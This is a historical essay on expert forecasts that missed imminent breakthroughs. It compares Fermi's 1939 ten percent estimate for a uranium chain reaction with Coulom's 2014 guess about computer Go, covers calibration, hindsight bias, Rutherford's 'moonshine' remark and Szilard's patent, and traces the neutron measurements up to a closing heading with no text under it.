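# When Experts Misjudged an Imminent Breakthrough: Fermi on the Chain Reaction and Coulom on Computer Go

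## Two forecasts and the ways a forecast can be wrong

In early 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi estimated a ten percent chance that uranium could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 he ran the first reactor. In May 2014 Wired magazine quoted Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the two leading programs for the board game Go, as guessing that a machine would need maybe ten more years to win without a handicap. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat a professional player in October 2015 and one of the world's greatest players the following March. Both men knew their subjects about as well as anyone. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite such cases when they argue about how reassured to be when an expert calls a development unlikely or far off.

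Fermi spoke within weeks of the discovery of fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium into two lighter ones. A neutron triggers the split, and if each split releases more neutrons, those can split further nuclei in a self-sustaining chain reaction. The physicist Edward Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that at the very end of January 1939, nobody knew whether the extra neutrons existed. Fermi's opinion is recorded in Leo Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, remembered Fermi calling a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague pressed him for a figure, answering ten percent. Szilard did not date the conversation, but he placed it before a letter he sent to France on 2 February. Fermi's reactor in Chicago first ran on 2 December 1942, three years and ten months after that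 letter.

Coulom made his forecast in a calmer setting, after a game of Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a weaker player may start with extra stones, called handicap stones, with more stones for a larger gap in strength. On 21 March 2014, Coulom's program Crazy Stone took four handicap stones against the top-ranked professional Yoda Norimoto and won by two and a half points, according to *History of Topics 2014* (2014), a news page of the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese Go association. In *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Alan Levinovitz, who covered the event for Wired, reports asking Coulom after the match when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The article came out on 12 May, according to a notice in the American Go E-Journal (2014). AlphaGo first beat a professional 17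 months later, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol 22 months after the article. Coulom apparently spoke about seven weeks before publication, which would make both intervals slightly longer.

| | Fermi | Coulom |
|---|---|---|
| When he spoke | Around the end of January 1939 | Spring 2014; in print on 12 May |
| The matter in doubt | Whether fission releases neutrons and can then sustain a chain reaction | When a Go program will win without handicap stones |
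| His answer | "Remote possibility", then ten percent | Maybe ten years |
| Probability given | 10% | None |
| Date given | None | About 2024 |
| What overtook it | First reactor, 2 December 1942 | Wins over Fan Hui (October 2015) and Lee Sedol (March 2016) |
| Interval | 3 years 10 months | 17 months and 22 months |
| Surviving record | Another man's later recollection | A magazine article from before the event |

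### A probability without a date, a date without a probability

Fermi gave only a probability and Coulom gave only a date, though people often tell the two stories together as if both men had made the same mistake.

Fermi's forecast was about possibility, or how likely it was that a chain reaction could be achieved at all, while Coulom's was about when a breakthrough in computer Go would come. A forecast of timing can be too early or too late. Fermi's doubt was of a different kind, because if a chain reaction were impossible, no amount of time would produce one.

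Fermi was forecasting whether a chain reaction was possible, a physical fact that physicists had not yet checked. Coulom could be wrong only about how long the work would take. Levinovitz reported that programmers were "virtually unanimous" that computers would eventually overtake human players, and that the scepticism he met came from the Go community.

Anyone who heard "remote possibility" in 1939 and stopped thinking about the matter had only three years and ten months before the first reactor started up. That interval doesn't measure Fermi's error, because his ten percent estimate would have been just as good or bad if the reactor had started up in 1960.

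With Coulom, the interval does measure an error, though the size of the error depends on what he meant. "Maybe ten years" is usually read as a median date, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article on expert surveys about AI, explains that a forecaster who names such a date is about as likely to be too early as too late. Since a median date will normally miss in one direction or the other, the size of the miss is of more interest than the fact that it missed.

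We cannot answer that from a median date alone. Two programmers in 2014 could both name 2024, even though one thinks the win will almost certainly fall between 2022 and 2026 and the other would be unsurprised by any year from 2015 to 2060. A win in 2015 would show that the first programmer badly misunderstood the field, but it would barely count against the second's forecast. Coulom's "maybe" and his dislike of predicting suggest that he was closer to the second, but we can't determine his range from what he said.

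In the published interview, Coulom said "maybe ten" years, but later accounts made his guess sound firmer. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper that announced AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote that people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away. They cited the Wired article and two older works, from 2000 and 2002, so only the article is evidence of opinion in 2014. Google Research's *AlphaGo*, a post from the same week, also reported that experts had predicted at least ten more years, but for a win over one of the world's elite professionals. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, was less definite at the press conference. Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go* reports him saying that many researchers had expected another five or ten years. "Maybe ten" puts ten years in the middle of the range,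 while "at least ten" makes it the minimum, so a win in the second year is a large miss for the first forecast and flatly refutes the second.

### Calibration and hindsight

The standard test of forecasts that come with a probability is calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster announces a ten percent chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Rain on any one of those days does not make her wrong. Median dates allow a similar check, since about half the events should happen before their median dates and half after. By Asterisk's count, the surveyed experts set their dates too early for six AI milestones and too late for six.

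*Failures in technology forecasting?*, an online reply to two authors who had used Fermi's case as a warning, suggests that he may have been well calibrated and that the chain reaction was simply the one time in ten that an event given a 10% chance happens. Testing this would require a larger set of Fermi's forecasts, not selected for its failures. One reader objected in the comments that the exact figure is a distraction. For this reader, the lesson about new technology is that Fermi must have lacked most of the information that would have settled the question, since he thought a chain reaction more likely impossible than possible.

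These two positions are compatible, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "ten percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Fermi may have been right to say ten percent given what he knew, and still have known too little for his opinion to offer much reassurance.

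A forecast can also go wrong in how people hear or repeat it. Most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than one chance in ten, as the same online reply points out. Anyone who heard only that phrase therefore came away with a worse forecast than Fermi's. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Fermi as voicing "90% confidence" that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. That is equivalent to giving it a ten percent chance, but it makes Fermi sound less open to the possibility.

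Readers can also misjudge a forecast through hindsight bias, the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. A radiologist who knows where a tumour later grew will find the faint shadow on the old scan obvious, even though the scan showed a dozen others like it. Anyone who reads about Fermi today knows that reactors work, so his estimate of ten percent looks almost foolish. It looks less foolish given Teller's recollection that nobody yet knew whether the neutrons were there.

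An appeal to hindsight bias can excuse too much, however, so Fermi's estimate should be compared with what other people concluded from the same facts at the time. Some evidence from that comparison counts against him. Szilard recalled that as soon as he heard of fission, he saw that the fragments must give off neutrons because they were too heavy for their electric charge. If that reasoning was available in January 1939, Fermi's ten percent may have been too low even then. But Szilard told the story years later, after events had proved him right, and hindsight can distort memory as well as judgement. The evidence about Coulom doesn't depend on later memory, because his words were in print before anyone outside DeepMind could have known how his forecast would turn out.

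### Which event counts as the breakthrough

A forecast is only as definite as the event that would settle it, and neither man named his event precisely.

According to Szilard, Fermi's 10 percent estimate covered two steps: that fission emits neutrons, and that a chain reaction can then be made. Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn saw the neutrons on 3 March 1939, about a month after the conversation. How much this should have raised Fermi's estimate depends on how he had divided his doubt between the two steps, which Szilard does not say. If he gave the neutrons a 50 percent chance and a chain reaction, given neutrons, a 20 percent chance, the two multiply to 10 percent, and the March experiment should have raised his estimate only to 20 percent. If he thought the neutrons were nearly the whole obstacle, the experiment should have brought him close to certainty.

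A serious obstacle remained. Neutrons can escape from the uranium, impurities can absorb them, or the uranium itself can absorb them without splitting. As *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, explains, a chain reaction occurs only if these losses are smaller than the surplus of neutrons from fission. This makes the reactor of December 1942 the natural test of Fermi's forecast. But Szilard had raised the subject because he feared a bomb, and for someone with that fear the relevant event is the first test explosion in July 1945, nearly six and a half years after the conversation. Depending on the event chosen, what Fermi had thought unlikely happened within a month, in just under four years or in more than six.

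Coulom's forecast is much less sensitive to which match counts as the breakthrough. The earliest candidate is the match of 5–9 October 2015, in which AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0. Fan was the European champion, but he held only the second of the nine professional ranks. Levinovitz had asked his question after a match against a player of the ninth rank, so the 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 fits the conversation better. A strict judge might wait until May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. Counting from the Wired article, the three matches came about 14, 18 and 30 percent of the way through the ten years Coulom allowed. His forecast was therefore too late by about seven years or more, whichever match is used.

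In 2007, according to Levinovitz, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, made much the same ten-year forecast that Coulom made later. Hsu's date of 2017 was nearly right, but he doubted that Monte Carlo methods, which judge a position by playing out many simulated games, would matter much in a program able to beat the best humans. AlphaGo relied on them, in combination with neural networks. Coulom, who had helped to invent the Monte Carlo approach, missed the date by most of a decade.

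Misses like these might show that a breakthrough can be close without looking close even to the people best placed to see it, or they might show only that anyone who searches a century of expert opinion for embarrassing remarks will find some. Which explanation is right affects how we should judge warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Yudkowsky uses Fermi's example to argue against putting off preparation for AGI until it is plainly near. But if experts cannot date a breakthrough in their own field, that may count against people who say there is hardly any time left as well as those who say there is plenty.

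## Expert opinion on atomic energy before fission, 1933 to 1938

When Fermi gave the chain reaction one chance in ten, physicists had been arguing about atomic energy for more than thirty years. They had known since the first studies of radium that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy, but they had no way to get it out without putting more in. Between 1933 and 1938, several of the most eminent physicists said publicly that they saw no prospect of finding one, and they had good reasons, given the physics of the time.

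### Why doubt was reasonable

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, used a new machine to fire protons, the positively charged particles found in every nucleus, at a lithium target. When a proton struck a lithium nucleus and split it into two helium nuclei, the reaction released about 17 million electron volts, a unit of energy used for single particles. The proton might carry a million electron volts or far fewer, so each split released much more energy than the proton supplied, and newspapers wrote of an end to manual labour.

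Bombarding nuclei with protons used far more energy than it released because almost all the protons missed. Only about one in a hundred million hit a nucleus, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists and the public received the discovery of fission. If each proton carries a million electron volts, a hundred million of them carry a hundred trillion, and the single hit releases 17 million. The experimenter puts in about six million times the energy he gets out. To break even, he would need roughly one proton in 17 to hit. Faster protons hit more often, partly because a nucleus is also positively charged and repels slow ones, but they also take more energy to produce.

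Neutrons carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. James Chadwick, also at Cambridge, identified neutrons in 1932, and Fermi's group in Rome later found that slow neutrons transform many nuclei more readily than fast ones. But experimenters had to make their neutrons by firing other particles at a target. Chadwick had fired alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, at beryllium. Most of those particles missed the beryllium nuclei, so making neutrons wasted energy too.

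### What Rutherford meant by "moonshine"

Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, gave his opinion on atomic energy at the British Association's meeting in September 1933. His remark survives in several wordings, which amount to different forecasts. Badash and colleagues quote him as saying that anyone who claims that people can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is "talking moonshine". Later retellings usually drop the qualification. It is also missing from the Times report of 12 September, quoted in Cartwright's *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024), but there Rutherford is discussing what to expect from "these processes", meaning bombardment with protons. *Lord Rutherford of Nelson, His 1908 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (Jarlskog, 2008) quotes a blunter statement from a 1933 talk, in which Rutherford says that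 scientists cannot control atomic energy to any commercial benefit and are "not likely ever to be able to do so".

These sentences may all come from one speech. The qualified remark accurately described the state of physics in 1933. MacGregor (2011), in *Ernest Rutherford*, likewise says that it holds for single reactions and that only a chain reaction changes this. Jarlskog's sentence is an open-ended forecast of what is possible, and it was wrong. Someone who knows only the word "moonshine" will assume that Rutherford was making that forecast, when he may mostly have been describing the physics of the time.

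Rutherford was less dismissive on other occasions. At a Royal Society gathering around 1930, he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on transforming nuclei might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether this was small talk or a hunch, though Hankey took it for a hunch. In a January 1936 lecture, Rutherford again called accelerators unpromising but said that the neutron "opens up new possibilities", if someone could find a method of "producing slow neutrons in quantity with little expenditure of energy". A chain reaction comes close to meeting that condition because it makes its own neutrons.

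In *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine": What did Rutherford Really Mean?*, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy, and that his public dismissals were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a dreadful weapon. This account of the article comes from *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark is not evidence of what Rutherford expected and should not be counted as a failed forecast.

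Some of the record fits this reading. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also attributes this fear to him. His private remarks fit less well. He assured an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on a planet this old, and that he slept soundly. He had little reason to mislead Smithells, but he apparently wrote this more than a decade before the neutron's discovery and could have changed his mind since. Badash and colleagues suspect that he was simply irritated by wild speculation. The simplest account is that Rutherford firmly disbelieved that accelerators could provide power and hadn't made up his mind about neutrons.

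### The range of opinion

The Associated Press asked American scientists about Rutherford's remark. Isidor Rabi of Columbia University, who would press Fermi for a figure in 1939, agreed with it, as did the chemists Victor La Mer and Samuel Lind. H. H. Sheldon, who chaired physics at New York University, refused to believe that all fundamental principles had been discovered. Ernest Lawrence, who was building ever larger accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of success but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship".

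The disagreement continued for the next five years, as Badash and colleagues document:

| | When | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | December 1934 | A headline from his visit to Pittsburgh reported that he thought the effort fruitless |
| Lev Landau, Soviet theorist | 1934 | Apparently hopeless with charged particles, but solved if a neutron reaction turns out to release further neutrons |
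| Frédéric Joliot, French physicist | 1935 | Confident that researchers would learn to produce explosive chain reactions |
| Arthur Eddington, British astrophysicist | 1935 | A "dream for idle moments", though a small and ominous cloud on the horizon |
| Niels Bohr, Danish physicist | January 1936 | The more physicists learned, "the remoter this goal seems to become" |
| H. C. Dickinson, US Bureau of Standards | Shortly before the discovery of fission | Possible, but not in practice attainable |

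None of the experts gave a probability, so nobody can check their calibration. Their remarks come from lectures and newspapers, which favour famous people and quotable opinions, so they aren't a survey of the field.

Some scientists who were hopeful about atomic energy understood the problem no better than those who doubted it. Lawrence was open to the idea, but he expected it to come from aiming particles at nuclei more accurately, which would have required an improvement by a factor of millions. Landau came much closer. He named the missing reaction, and he agreed with Rutherford about charged particles. Bohr thought that blowing a nucleus apart would take far more violent impacts than any machine could deliver, but a slow neutron turned out to be enough to split uranium.

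In a 1946 review, Fermi recalled a general opinion among physicists that a large-scale release of nuclear energy would have to wait for "some new phenomenon" (quoted in Esposito and Pisanti (2008), *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile*). That opinion was correct, and the new phenomenon was fission. The doubters were wrong only if they concluded that the need for a discovery put atomic energy a long way off. Physicists had discovered the neutron, artificial radioactivity and the special effect of slow neutrons between 1932 and 1934. None of these solved the problem, but the pace of discovery gave some reason to expect more surprises.

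### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard took Rutherford's remark as a challenge. He had read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, and he went to Cambridge with a scheme of his own. An alpha particle would knock a proton out of a light element, and the proton would then split a lithium nucleus into two alpha particles, each of which could start another round. The number of particles would double every round if every particle hit a nucleus, but almost all of them would miss, as they did in the accelerators. Rutherford complained about the visit to the first person he met in the corridor, and Szilard told Edward Teller that he had been "thrown out".

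Szilard's better idea was to use neutrons instead of charged particles. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it could sustain a chain reaction. The piece has to be large because neutrons near the surface escape before they hit a nucleus. Szilard remembered thinking of this as he crossed a London street. Cartwright dates the moment to the day after Rutherford's pronouncement, while Badash and colleagues suggest that the rebuff in Cambridge may have led Szilard to think of neutrons. The evidence for the order of events is largely Szilard's own memory.

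He began filing patent applications in the spring of 1934. The one on chain reactions is a dated record of what he had in mind, and it is much less clear than the story of the street crossing. Its main example links two reactions:

- A carbon-12 nucleus absorbs a "double neutron", meaning two neutrons bound together. It keeps one, becoming carbon-13, and releases the other.
- A beryllium-9 nucleus absorbs that single neutron and releases a double neutron, leaving beryllium-8. The double neutron goes on to the next carbon nucleus.

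One full round would release about 3.3 million electron volts, compared with about 200 million from a single fission. Nobody had observed a double neutron, and the scheme could not have worked because two neutrons do not stay bound together. Even if they did, each step would take in one particle and release one, so the chain could not grow and would end as soon as a particle escaped or struck the wrong nucleus.

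Szilard also proposed a chain that would grow, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and gives off two. Each reaction uses up about 1.7 million electron volts, so the chain could not have sustained itself. The mistake was understandable because, as Esposito and Pisanti explain, physicists then believed that beryllium was unstable and would release neutrons as it broke up. The published atomic masses supported this belief. The patent also describes a power plant with a neutron source, a heat exchanger and a turbine, although Szilard had not found a fuel for it.

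People who have studied Szilard's patent disagree about how much credit he deserves for it. A physicist who read it in 1935 could reasonably have set it aside, because it relied on particles nobody had observed, its worked examples failed, and it gave no evidence that any element behaved in the required way. Readers today can pick out its correct parts because they know about fission.

Szilard's defenders reply that this undervalues him. Inventors draft patents broadly on purpose, so some of the apparent muddle may be legal caution. An application from March 1934 described chains of ordinary single neutrons and named uranium and thorium as elements that might break up and release energy. The patent also described how a large enough quantity of the right substance would explode, and Szilard assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The physicists who ignored him did so without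 seeing the application or studying his double neutrons, and many of them did not believe in atomic energy.

The defence is strongest on that last point and weakest on uranium. Szilard picked uranium because it emits alpha particles, which doesn't show that a neutron can split it. But his general idea did not depend on his examples. It required an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs, and experimenters could have tested the elements one at a time. Szilard wanted to do this in 1934, but British physicists were not enthusiastic. They had good reason to reject his device but much less reason to leave the idea untested, because a full search would have reached uranium.

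### The fission that nobody noticed

In 1934, Fermi's group was already bombarding one element after another with neutrons, but to make new radioactive substances, not to look for a chain reaction. Uranium, then the heaviest known element, produced several new radioactivities in which the nucleus emitted an electron. A nucleus that emits an electron gains a unit of positive charge and becomes the next element in the periodic table, so the natural conclusion was that the group had made element 93, the first beyond uranium. Fermi thought it was too early to claim this, according to Badash and colleagues, but the Italian press announced it anyway.

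The group had split uranium. *Maria Goeppert Mayer's Theoretical Work on Rare-Earth and Transuranic Elements* (2008) recounts that the supposed element 93 was a mixture of fission fragments, and that Irène Curie in Paris was also splitting atoms without knowing it. The German chemist Ida Noddack raised the possibility almost at once, in a 1934 paper that Cartwright quotes. She called it conceivable that the nucleus "breaks up into several large fragments", which would be isotopes of known elements. She sent the paper to Fermi, who found it too speculative, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*.

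Fermi had a reason to think so: in every known transmutation of a heavy element, the product lay within a step or two of the starting element in the periodic table. A uranium nucleus breaking into two large pieces would have been unlike any of them. However, the measured masses of the elements were already accurate enough to show that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. Noddack's suggestion was strange, but it broke no known law, and chemists could have tested it by looking for lighter elements among the products.

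The physicists in Rome also came close to seeing fission directly. They wrapped their uranium in aluminium foil to block the alpha particles that uranium naturally emits, and the foil stopped the fission fragments as well. Without it, their instruments would have registered unusually large pulses of energy. Emilio Segrè, a member of the group, later wrote that nobody can say whether they would have interpreted the pulses correctly. If they had, fission would have been known by about 1935, and Bohr would have given his lecture on the receding goal after the discovery instead of three years before it. The date of the discovery depended on a layer of foil, so no forecaster could have predicted it.

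Chemists in Berlin and Paris spent the next few years investigating what neutrons did to uranium. They studied as many as sixteen radioactivities and assigned ten of them to elements heavier than uranium. Fermi received the 1938 Nobel Prize in Physics partly for showing that neutrons produce new radioactive elements.

Szilard, meanwhile, was losing confidence in his idea as he tested it. Beryllium had not worked, and by 1938 his best remaining candidate was indium, which showed more forms of radioactivity than its known isotopes could explain. He thought neutrons might be splitting it. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled spending two weeks on experiments in Rochester, New York, and finding an explanation that did not involve splitting. He then gave up on the chain reaction. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the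 process work.

Szilard had good grounds for the decision, since his most promising elements had failed in tests. But that same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Szilard heard the news in January. On the 26th, a day after a team at Columbia detected fission in its own experiment, he cabled London to cancel his letter.

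## Fermi's ten percent and what followed, 1939 to 1942

On 26 January 1939, the day Szilard cabled London to save his patent, Fermi and Niels Bohr announced the discovery of fission at a physics conference in Washington. Fermi had reached New York about three weeks before the news did. He had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife. He gave his estimate of ten percent within days of the conference.

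### How a nucleus splits

A heavy nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid. A short-range attraction holds its particles together, as surface tension holds a drop, while its protons repel one another electrically. In uranium, which has 92 protons, the two forces nearly balance, and absorbing one neutron can stretch the nucleus until it pinches in two. Otto Frisch worked out this picture with his aunt Lise Meitner, and then in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (1939) he put the energy released at about 200 million electron volts, roughly twelve times what Cockcroft and Walton got from splitting lithium.

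Each fission uses up the neutron that caused it, and in 1939 producing another took far more energy than the fission released. A chain reaction therefore depended on whether the fragments emitted neutrons, and how many.

It also depended on which uranium nuclei were splitting. Natural uranium contains different isotopes, forms of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Slow neutrons split uranium-235, but uranium-238 mostly absorbs them without splitting. Bohr proposed this on theoretical grounds in February 1939, and experimenters confirmed it a year later. Fermi did not know this when he gave his estimate.

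### The conversation at Columbia

Szilard had meant to speak to Fermi at once, but he caught a cold in the rain at Princeton and spent a week or more in bed with a fever. When he recovered, he went to see Isidor Rabi at Columbia. Rabi told him that Fermi had already had similar ideas and had talked about them in Washington. Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that they should keep the matter secret, because fission very likely released neutrons, which might lead to a chain reaction and to bombs.

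A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" The two men went to Fermi's office to ask why. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi replied that there was a "remote possibility that neutrons may be emitted in the fission of uranium" and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote. "Well, ten per cent," Fermi said, and Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it.

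The figure therefore covered both steps, but not the bomb that Szilard feared. Fermi was also defending his refusal of a request for secrecy, so "Nuts!" may have been about the request more than the physics.

All of this comes from Szilard, who told the story on tape some twenty years later. The transcript survives among his papers with *America 1938 through November 1940*, a draft for a book, and its wording of the exchange matches the printed version. The editors therefore reproduced his account faithfully, but he may still have misremembered the conversation. He got at least one date from the same period wrong. He says he heard of fission at Princeton early in January, but Bohr, who brought the news, did not land in New York until the 16th.

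There is another small doubt about the phrase "remote possibility." The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), paraphrases a letter of 2 February from Szilard to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, in which Szilard calls it a remote possibility that he will need to send a cable. Szilard may have picked up the phrase from Fermi that week, or he may have attributed his own phrase to Fermi. The ten percent figure is harder to doubt, because Rabi's reply makes no sense without it.

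### What Fermi was doing at the time

Fermi had raised the possibility of a chain reaction himself, in Washington, before Szilard spoke to him about it, though the story is often told as if Szilard brought him the idea and he dismissed it. According to one account that Weart cites, Fermi also roughly calculated the size of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would leave in Manhattan. He then concluded that such an explosion would not happen, because a splitting nucleus seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons.

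He tested that conclusion straight away. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that Fermi was running experiments that might give the first reliable results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was trying to understand what went on in uranium, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was. On 24 February the news agency Science Service quoted him as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present. In March he briefed the US Navy. According to *Statement Of The Problem*, he described both a controlled reaction with slow neutrons and an explosive one with fast neutrons, and warned that the data might not support accurate predictions.

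Someone who gives an idea one chance in ten can reasonably spend a month testing it if the experiment is cheap and the answer important. Fermi's conduct fits his ten percent estimate quite well, "remote possibility" less well, and "Nuts!" hardly at all. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

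### Counting the neutrons

To find new neutrons, an experimenter has to tell them apart from the ones used to cause the fissions. Szilard solved this by using a source that emitted only slow neutrons, which gamma rays from radium knock out of beryllium. Any fast neutrons then had to come from the uranium. He borrowed 2,000 dollars from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium, and had his block of beryllium sent from England.

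On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn set a neutron source beside 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide at Columbia. A sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, could shield the uranium, and a helium-filled chamber registered fast neutrons as electrical pulses. *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (1939) reported about 5 pulses a minute with the shield in place and about 50 without it. As a control, they repeated the comparison with lead in place of the uranium. They attributed the roughly 45 extra pulses a minute to neutrons from fission.

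The number of neutrons per fission was harder to measure. Szilard and Zinn counted 45 fissions a minute in a thin surface layer of uranium oxide weighing about 0.13 grams, then scaled up to 800,000 a minute for the full 2.3 kilograms. After correcting for the neutrons that missed the chamber or passed through its helium without a collision, they got "about two" per fission. At that rate the uranium emitted 1.6 million neutrons a minute and the chamber registered roughly one in 35,000 of them, so any error in the correction directly affected the result. They called the figure a rough estimate and attributed the uncertainty mainly to how neutrons collide with helium.

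Fermi and his colleagues found the neutrons independently. His first attempt went badly because his source produced fast neutrons, which hid the ones he was looking for, so he borrowed Szilard's source. In Paris, Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski reached the same result and published first. In April they estimated about 3.5 neutrons per fission.

The correct value is about 2.5 neutrons per fission, so Columbia's estimate was too low and the one from Paris too high. Weart writes that two neutrons per fission made a chain reaction look only barely possible. The French figure persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect, and it prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments. Badash and colleagues report that G. P. Thomson, in London, thought a uranium power source had an even chance. In May, *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission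 of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939) already discussed how to stop a pile of uranium from running out of control.

Szilard had tried to keep these results out of print. He and Edward Teller argued for secrecy at a meeting in Washington in March. Fermi disagreed, but he was outvoted and agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Then they learned of the first French paper, and Fermi saw no point in continued secrecy. Szilard and his friends cabled Paris to ask for a delay, and Joliot's group answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. George Pegram, who headed the Columbia department, decided in favour of publication. The ban Szilard wanted took hold in the United States only in mid-1940.

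### From water to graphite

Uranium also absorbs neutrons without splitting, so the number of new neutrons for each one absorbed is more useful than the number per fission. Anderson, Fermi and Szilard measured this in the spring of 1939, using a tank of water containing dissolved manganese sulphate (*Neutron production and absorption in uranium*, 1939). Manganese becomes radioactive in proportion to the slow neutrons around it, and its activity showed that adding uranium to the tank raised their total number. A similar experiment in Paris had found a surplus of only about five percent. The Columbia group put the yield at about 1.5 new neutrons for each slow neutron absorbed, according to *Balance of Emission and Absorption of Neutrons by Uranium*, a page from Szilard's papers.

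The water in the tank also served as a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons through collisions. Fission neutrons start out fast, and as they slow down they pass through a range of speeds at which uranium-238 readily captures them. If the moderator slows them quickly enough, many get through this range before they meet any uranium. Once slow, they are effective at splitting uranium-235.

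Szilard and Fermi believed for a while that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek visited and told them they were wrong. Water absorbs neutrons too, so they would have to use less of it, but then more neutrons would meet uranium while still at speeds where uranium captures them. Placzek recommended helium, which Fermi found so impractical that he joked about it. Fermi kept trying to make water work. Szilard gave up on it and in early July calculated that graphite, a form of carbon, looked very promising.

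Szilard recalled that between June 1939 and April 1940 nobody in the United States ran any experiments aimed at a chain reaction. A government committee, set up after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, had promised 6,000 dollars for graphite, which was slow to arrive. When it did, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Pegram persuaded Fermi to keep this result secret. German physicists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough.

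Doubt about whether the reaction would work continued well after Fermi's conversation with Szilard. According to *Statement Of The Problem*, physicists in the summer of 1940 could pose the question clearly but were far from able to answer it. That year the committee's chairman dissolved a group of scientific advisers that included Fermi and Szilard. Szilard remembered the reason as a fear that Congress would investigate if the government spent half a million dollars on the advice of recent immigrants and uranium then failed to sustain a chain reaction. He said work stopped for another six months. Estimates at the time were that settling the question would take about a year and $100,000, so part of the time between Fermi's ten percent estimate and his reactor was spent waiting for money.

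### How narrow the margin was

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions caused by each fission. For a lattice of uranium and moderator so large that no neutrons escape, physicists calculate it as a product of four factors:

k = η × ε × p × f

- η (eta) is the number of fast neutrons produced for each slow neutron that uranium absorbs.
- ε (epsilon) is a small bonus from fissions that fast neutrons cause before they slow down.
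- p is the fraction of neutrons that escape capture by uranium-238 while slowing.
- f is the fraction of slow neutrons absorbed by uranium, and not by the moderator or impurities.

In his wartime report on the first reactor, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) estimated that the pile produced about 13 percent more neutrons than survived slowing down. That makes p about 1 ÷ 1.13, or 0.885, if we ignore the few that escaped. He put the average k of the materials at about 1.054. Later standard values for natural uranium in graphite are about 1.33 for η and 1.03 for ε. Combined with Fermi's p and k, these give an f of about 0.87.

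When uranium absorbs 100 slow neutrons, it produces 133 fast ones. Fast fission raises the number to 137. Capture as the neutrons slow down reduces it to 121, and the graphite and impurities absorb another 16. That leaves 105 for uranium to absorb in the next cycle, a gain of about five percent.

A shortfall of about five percent in any one factor would have kept the pile from sustaining a chain reaction at any size. This would have happened, for example, if fission had released an average of 2.37 neutrons instead of 2.5, with everything else unchanged. With two neutrons, the figure Columbia first reported, k would have been about 0.84. With the 3.5 reported from Paris, k would have been nearly 1.5, and the reactor would have been easy to build.

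### The test piles and the reactor

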